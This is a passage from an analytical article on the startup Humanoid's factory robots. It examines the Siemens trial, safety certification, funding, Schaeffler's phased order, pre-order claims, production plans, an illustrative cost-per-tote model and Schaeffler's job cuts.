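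Neither company has reported an accident. But if the robot worked ten eight-hour days without one, the true rate could still be as high as one accident every 27 hours, at 95 percent confidence. A trial this short can't show that the robot is safe, so its safety has to come from the design.

Sokolov told Wessling in December 2025 that Humanoid designs and tests its robots "in line with key regulations" on machinery, electrical systems and workplace safety. This describes the company's practice but does not show that the robots are certified. For comparison, Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* names the standards that the Mantis arm meets, ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and the Finnish body that certified it.

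Humanoid always intended the Alpha as a test model. When it launched in September 2025, Reuters reported that factory trials would help shape a Beta version, planned for the third quarter of 2026. According to humanoid.guide, the company aims to have a product fully certified by late 2027 under the standards for mobile robots and for robot arms that work near people. That product would have to meet the new Machinery Regulation from the start, but it could reach customers several months before the fuller AI requirements apply.

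## What would the work cost, and who has ordered the robots?

Siemens has not announced an order for Humanoid's robots. In January the two companies left open whether more tasks and robots would follow. Stephan Schlauss, the Siemens manufacturing manager, sounded more enthusiastic in Humanoid's release, saying he was "eager to advance this promising technology across our factory network", but he didn't specify a number of robots, a factory or a date. Siemens' April release has "deploying humanoids in industrial operations" in its title, although the text describes a finished test and doesn't mention a purchase.

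No later commitment has become public. In September, *34,000 Pre-Orders, $2.4 Billion Pipeline* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that Humanoid had "major pilots underway with Siemens, SAP, and Ford". Neither Siemens nor Humanoid has announced a second pilot together. Koetsier probably meant the trials Humanoid had already completed.

Siemens is also testing a robot from one of Humanoid's competitors, the Chinese company AgiBot. On 8 December Christa (2026), in *PIA und Siemens erproben humanoide Roboter in der Relaisfertigung*, reported that the automation company PIA is working with AgiBot on a pilot project at Siemens' plant in Amberg, where the robots are meant for relay production. AgiBot had 28.8 percent of worldwide humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other maker, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

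The Amberg pilot shows that the successful trial at Erlangen gave Humanoid no exclusive claim on Siemens' other factories. Siemens may still be interested in Humanoid, since large manufacturers often test several suppliers before they buy.

### Did Siemens invest in Humanoid?

Siemens may have considered buying a stake in Humanoid. On 17 July, *英国机器人公司Humanoid融资1.5亿美元，跻身独角兽* (周, 2026) relayed a report by the American news site The Information, whose unnamed source said that Siemens and Bosch were discussing a follow-on investment. Humanoid hoped to raise another $80 million to $100 million through the follow-on investment by September.

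Four days later Humanoid announced that it had raised $152 million, which brought its total funding to $270 million and valued the company at $1.35 billion (Humanoid, 2026). The venture capital firm Prime Movers Lab led the round, and Schaeffler, Bosch, Fubon Financial Holding Venture Capital and Aglaé Ventures also took part. The list of investors does not include Siemens. Koetsier still gave the total as $270 million in September, so the follow-on investment, if it happened, came later or was not announced.

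Humanoid's $1.35 billion valuation is probably consistent with the $1.2 billion in the earlier report. The higher figure is "post-money", which means it includes the $152 million that investors have just paid in. Without that cash, the company was valued at $1.198 billion.

Reuters' *Robotics startup Humanoid raises $152 million Series A round* gives the same amounts, though Reuters got them from Humanoid. The round shows that investors expect the company to sell many robots. It is weaker evidence of demand from customers, because two of the five named investors have other business with Humanoid. Bosch will build Humanoid's robots, and Schaeffler will use them and supply parts for them.

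### What has Schaeffler agreed to?

Schaeffler is the only customer with a published agreement for a large number of robots. Drives & Controls' *UK humanoid developer will supply 100s of robots to Schaeffler* (2026) describes the first version of the deal, which covered hundreds of robots over five years. In May, Humanoid (2026) announced a "binding, phased" agreement with a target of a four-digit number of wheeled robots at Schaeffler's factories by 2032.

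SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) narrows this to between 1,000 and 2,000. According to the source cited by 周, the agreement is for up to 1,850 robots over five years, worth $300 million. Neither company has confirmed those numbers. If they are right, Humanoid's headline about "thousands" of robots is an exaggeration, since the maximum is below 2,000.

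The word "binding" also needs qualifying, because the rollout is staged. Under the earlier version, Schaeffler first tests Beta robots, the successors to the Alpha used at Erlangen, for efficiency, availability, reliability, and ease of servicing and integration. Humanoid offers the next generation for a fee only after this validation. The May agreement keeps the stages. Robots are to handle boxes in live production at Herzogenaurach from December 2026 to June 2027. The Schweinfurt plan starts with three months of demonstrations and integration tests, followed by three months on site to check that the robots can run steadily at close to full production scale.

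After that the companies will assess performance and expand. Schaeffler is therefore probably committed only to the first phase and a procedure for continuing, and could stop well short of 1,850 robots if they perform poorly. The required values are not public, but Schaeffler's criteria include availability and reliability, which the Erlangen figures don't establish. The first half of 2027 should therefore produce much better evidence than the two weeks at Siemens, at least for Schaeffler.

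Schaeffler also plans to use 1,000 of Hexagon's AEON robots by the same year, and could shift work between the two suppliers.

In return for Schaeffler's order, Humanoid will buy more than half of the joint actuators for its wheeled robots from Schaeffler until 2031. Actuators are the motor units that move the joints, and the companies expect the total to reach at least a million. Assuming one actuator for each of the robot's 29 joints, 1,850 robots need about 54,000, while a million would be enough for about 34,000 robots. Schaeffler's supply business with Humanoid therefore depends on robot sales to many other companies, and its own order helps to attract them. An order from a factory owner with no such interest would be stronger evidence of demand for the robots.

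### Are there really 34,000 orders?

Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders, a figure The Next Web reported in July and Koetsier in September. That is nearly as many humanoids as all makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026, which Counterpoint put at about 38,000. Much of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, not factories.

The source cited by 周 gave a much smaller figure of more than 10,000 robots on order. The people involved probably counted different things, since the two July reports are only four days apart and growth can't explain the difference. The larger number may include letters of intent or looser expressions of interest, while the smaller one covers agreements with defined terms.

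Even the 10,000 take effect only if Humanoid's robots meet standards for performance and stability. Until then, a customer can presumably cancel, and Humanoid can't treat the orders as income. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what the standards are, or whether the conditions for the other 24,000 are stricter or looser. Koetsier values all the pre-orders at $2.4 billion and calls them a "pipeline", a sales term for business that a company hopes to win.

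A conditional order is still some evidence, because a company that negotiates performance standards has usually thought about where it would put the robots. But the company risks little by signing and may sign similar agreements with several makers, so for now the figure of 34,000 is best read as a measure of interest.

### When will customers get them?

These are the plans of Humanoid and its partners:

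| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| fourth quarter of 2026 | Beta robots reach the first customers |
| December 2026 to June 2027 | first phase at two Schaeffler sites |
| August 2027 | Bosch starts series production |
| late 2027 | fully certified product |
| 2030 | production of 150,000 robots |
| 2032 | full number of robots at Schaeffler |

The Beta was originally due in the third quarter of 2026, but by July Humanoid was promising it for the fourth. Three months is a short delay for a new machine, but there appears to be no report of a Beta reaching a customer by early December.

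Bosch signed up as contract manufacturer in May, after a trial at its site in Bühl in the Black Forest. According to Humanoid (2026), Bosch will build HMND 01 robots for the European market and advise on making the design cheaper, more reliable and easier to produce and repair. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Bosch will humanoide Roboter im Schwarzwald bauen* (2026) reports that series production in Bühl will start in August 2027. The robots for Schaeffler's first phase must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely Humanoid's own workshops.

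An AI-written summary above the newspaper's article mentions several hundred robots to begin with. That is plausible, but Bosch gives no details of quantities or staff, according to All About Industries' *Bosch Plans to Build Humanoid Robots Starting Next Year*, which is based on a report by the German news agency dpa. The same article describes the planned robots as having legs. This is probably a mistake, since Humanoid announced in July that it would use its new funding to start mass production of wheeled robots.

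Several hundred robots would cover the start of Schaeffler's rollout but only a small part of the pre-orders. Koetsier reports that Humanoid wants to reach 150,000 robots by 2030. If that target is for annual production and Bosch built 500 in its first year, output would have to grow about 300-fold in roughly three years. Car suppliers know how to expand a production line, so building the robots may be easier than finding 150,000 places where they do the work well enough.

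### What does it cost to move one tote?

Humanoid and Siemens have published no price for the robot or for the Erlangen trial, so a cost per tote can only be an illustration. It is still useful, because it shows which of the unknown figures matter most. The calculation starts from these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a robot | $162,000 | $300 million divided by 1,850 robots |
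| Working life | 5 years | length of the reported Schaeffler deal |
| Working time | 16 hours a day, 250 days a year | invented, two shifts |
| Pace | 60 moves an hour | published Erlangen figure |
| Cost of a worker | $40 an hour, with employer's costs | invented |
| Length of an intervention | 1 minute | invented |

In five years the robot works for 20,000 hours and makes 1.2 million moves. The cost of one move is

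*c* = *P*/*N* + *f* *m* *W*/60,

where *P* is the price, *N* the number of moves in the robot's life, *f* the share of moves that need help, *m* the length of an intervention in minutes and *W* the hourly cost of the worker who helps.

The robot alone costs 13.5 cents a move, or $8.10 an hour. If one move in ten needs help, the worker's time adds 6.7 cents, for a total of 20.2 cents. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time and never recovers by itself would need help that often. If only one move in a hundred needs help, the worker's time adds 0.7 cents and the total is 14.2 cents.

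At $40 an hour, a person who moves about 200 totes an hour also costs 20 cents a tote. To match the cost of the more reliable robot, the person would have to move 282 an hour. Whether a person or a robot is cheaper at Erlangen depends on the job. The hypothetical worker who carried 250 totes an hour to a conveyor five metres away would cost 16 cents a tote, less than the robot that often needs help and more than the one that rarely does.

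Each row of the next table changes only one of the original assumptions. The last column gives the pace at which a person costs the same as a robot that needs help with one move in ten.

| Change | Robot alone | With help on 1 in 10 | With help on 1 in 100 | Equal human pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.5¢ | 20.2¢ | 14.2¢ | 198 an hour |
| price of $70,000 | 5.8¢ | 12.5¢ | 6.5¢ | 320 |
| 83 moves an hour, as at Ford | 9.8¢ | 16.4¢ | 10.4¢ | 244 |
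| 13 hours a day, because of charging | 16.6¢ | 23.3¢ | 17.3¢ | 172 |
| 8 hours a day | 27.0¢ | 33.7¢ | 27.7¢ | 119 |
| upkeep of 10% of the price each year | 20.3¢ | 26.9¢ | 20.9¢ | 149 |
| 5 minutes for each intervention | 13.5¢ | 46.8¢ | 16.8¢ | 85 |
| worker at $20 an hour | 13.5¢ | 16.8¢ | 13.8¢ | 119 |

Long interventions add the most to the cost. If someone needs five minutes to pick up scattered parts, and this happens with every tenth tote, the help costs more than twice as much as the robot. The robot would also stand still half the time and could hardly keep up 60 moves an hour. The length of an intervention matters much less when only one move in a hundred goes wrong.

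Working time has the next largest effect. A factory pays for the robot whether or not there are totes to move, so a robot that is busy for one shift instead of two costs twice as much per tote. Charging has a smaller effect. A robot that charges for one hour after every four hours of work can work about 13 hours in a 16-hour day.

Electricity would be a minor cost. Even if the robot drew a full kilowatt at 25 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for each move would cost less than half a cent.

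### How reliable is the price?

The price of $162,000 is the least certain assumption. Schaeffler will pay for the robots as a service rather than buy them outright, and Humanoid says the service includes maintenance, software updates, round-the-clock technical support and a connection to the fleet software. The 13.5 cents may therefore already cover upkeep, in which case the row that adds upkeep counts it twice.

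But the real cost could also be much higher, because the robots will arrive in stages. If Schaeffler receives them evenly over five years and the $300 million pays only for service during that time, the average robot works for two and a half years. The cost then doubles to 27 cents a move, the same as in the row for eight hours a day.

The pre-orders suggest a lower price of about $70,000 a robot ($2.4 billion divided by 34,000). This may be the price without five years of service, or a discount that Humanoid expects to afford once Bosch builds the robots in large numbers. The other customers haven't paid this price yet, so it remains uncertain.

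Koetsier reports that Humanoid wants its robots to pay for themselves within a year. That looks ambitious for moving totes. Suppose a person moves 200 totes an hour and a robot moves 60. Each hour, the robot saves 18 minutes of the person's work, worth $12. If it needs help six times an hour, that help costs $4, which leaves a saving of $8 an hour, or $32,000 a year. At a price of $162,000, the robot would take about five years to pay for itself.

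At the Erlangen pace, a robot that costs $70,000 and needs help on only one move in a hundred would pay for itself in about 18 months. To do so in one year, it would have to make about 91 moves an hour, slightly more than the 83 that Humanoid reported at Ford. The robot would pay for itself sooner where people work more slowly. If a heavy load or a long walk limits a person to 100 totes an hour, the same robot would take about nine months at the Erlangen pace.

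In these sums, saved minutes count as saved money, which is true only if the factory can use them. To replace one person who moves 200 totes an hour, the factory needs at least three robots and a share of a fourth. At the higher failure rate, those robots would need help 20 times an hour, so somebody would still spend a third of the hour at the same station. It would be hard to give that person other work in between, because the robots would stop every three minutes. At the lower failure rate, they would stop every half-hour, and one person could look after several stations.

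### Labour shortages and job cuts

Neither announcement of the Erlangen trial describes what would happen to the people who now move the totes. The companies argue more generally that robots will fill jobs that factories can't find workers for. In April Nvidia's Deepu Talla spoke of "tackling the labor shortages", and Humanoid also cited labor shortages when it announced its funding.

Humanoid's founder, Artem Sokolov, also told Wessling that robots mean less strain for the team and that each additional one can raise overall productivity by up to 7 percent. Less strain is a reasonable expectation when a robot takes over the lifting. The 7 percent can't be right as it stands, because ten more robots could then almost double the productivity of a factory of any size. He told The Robot Report that the benefits Humanoid would measure include lower spending on recruitment and training, and "labor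 savings", which a company can make even if it has no shortage of workers.

Schaeffler, Humanoid's largest customer, is cutting jobs. *3460 Stellen weg* (Ciupek, 2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that the company would eliminate 3,460 positions in Europe, about 2,660 of them in Germany. The cuts affect 16 sites, five of which are due to close. They include jobs at Herzogenaurach and in special machinery at Schweinfurt, the two places where Humanoid's robots are supposed to start work.

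There is no evidence that the robots caused the cuts. Schaeffler blames weak demand for combustion engine parts, the slow growth of electric cars, stronger competition, high staff costs in Germany and too many layers of management. The timing also makes a connection less likely, because Schaeffler plans to make most of the cuts in 2027 and 2028, when Humanoid will have delivered few robots. Even the full 1,850 robots would be only one for every 58 of the company's 108,000 employees.

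Employers can be short of workers for one job while cutting another. A toolmaker who loses a job at Schaeffler may live far from the site that needs someone to move boxes, or may not want that work. But the cuts weaken the claim that factories need humanoids mainly because they can't find people. Schaeffler names high staff costs as a problem, which gives it a reason to automate even if it has plenty of applicants.

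Ciupek points out that Schaeffler hopes to replace some of the lost jobs with new business, including parts for humanoid robots, but that these markets are uncertain and are not growing in the places that are losing jobs. The robots could create work for people who build their actuators or assemble them in Bühl without helping those who lose their jobs in Dortmund or Morbach.
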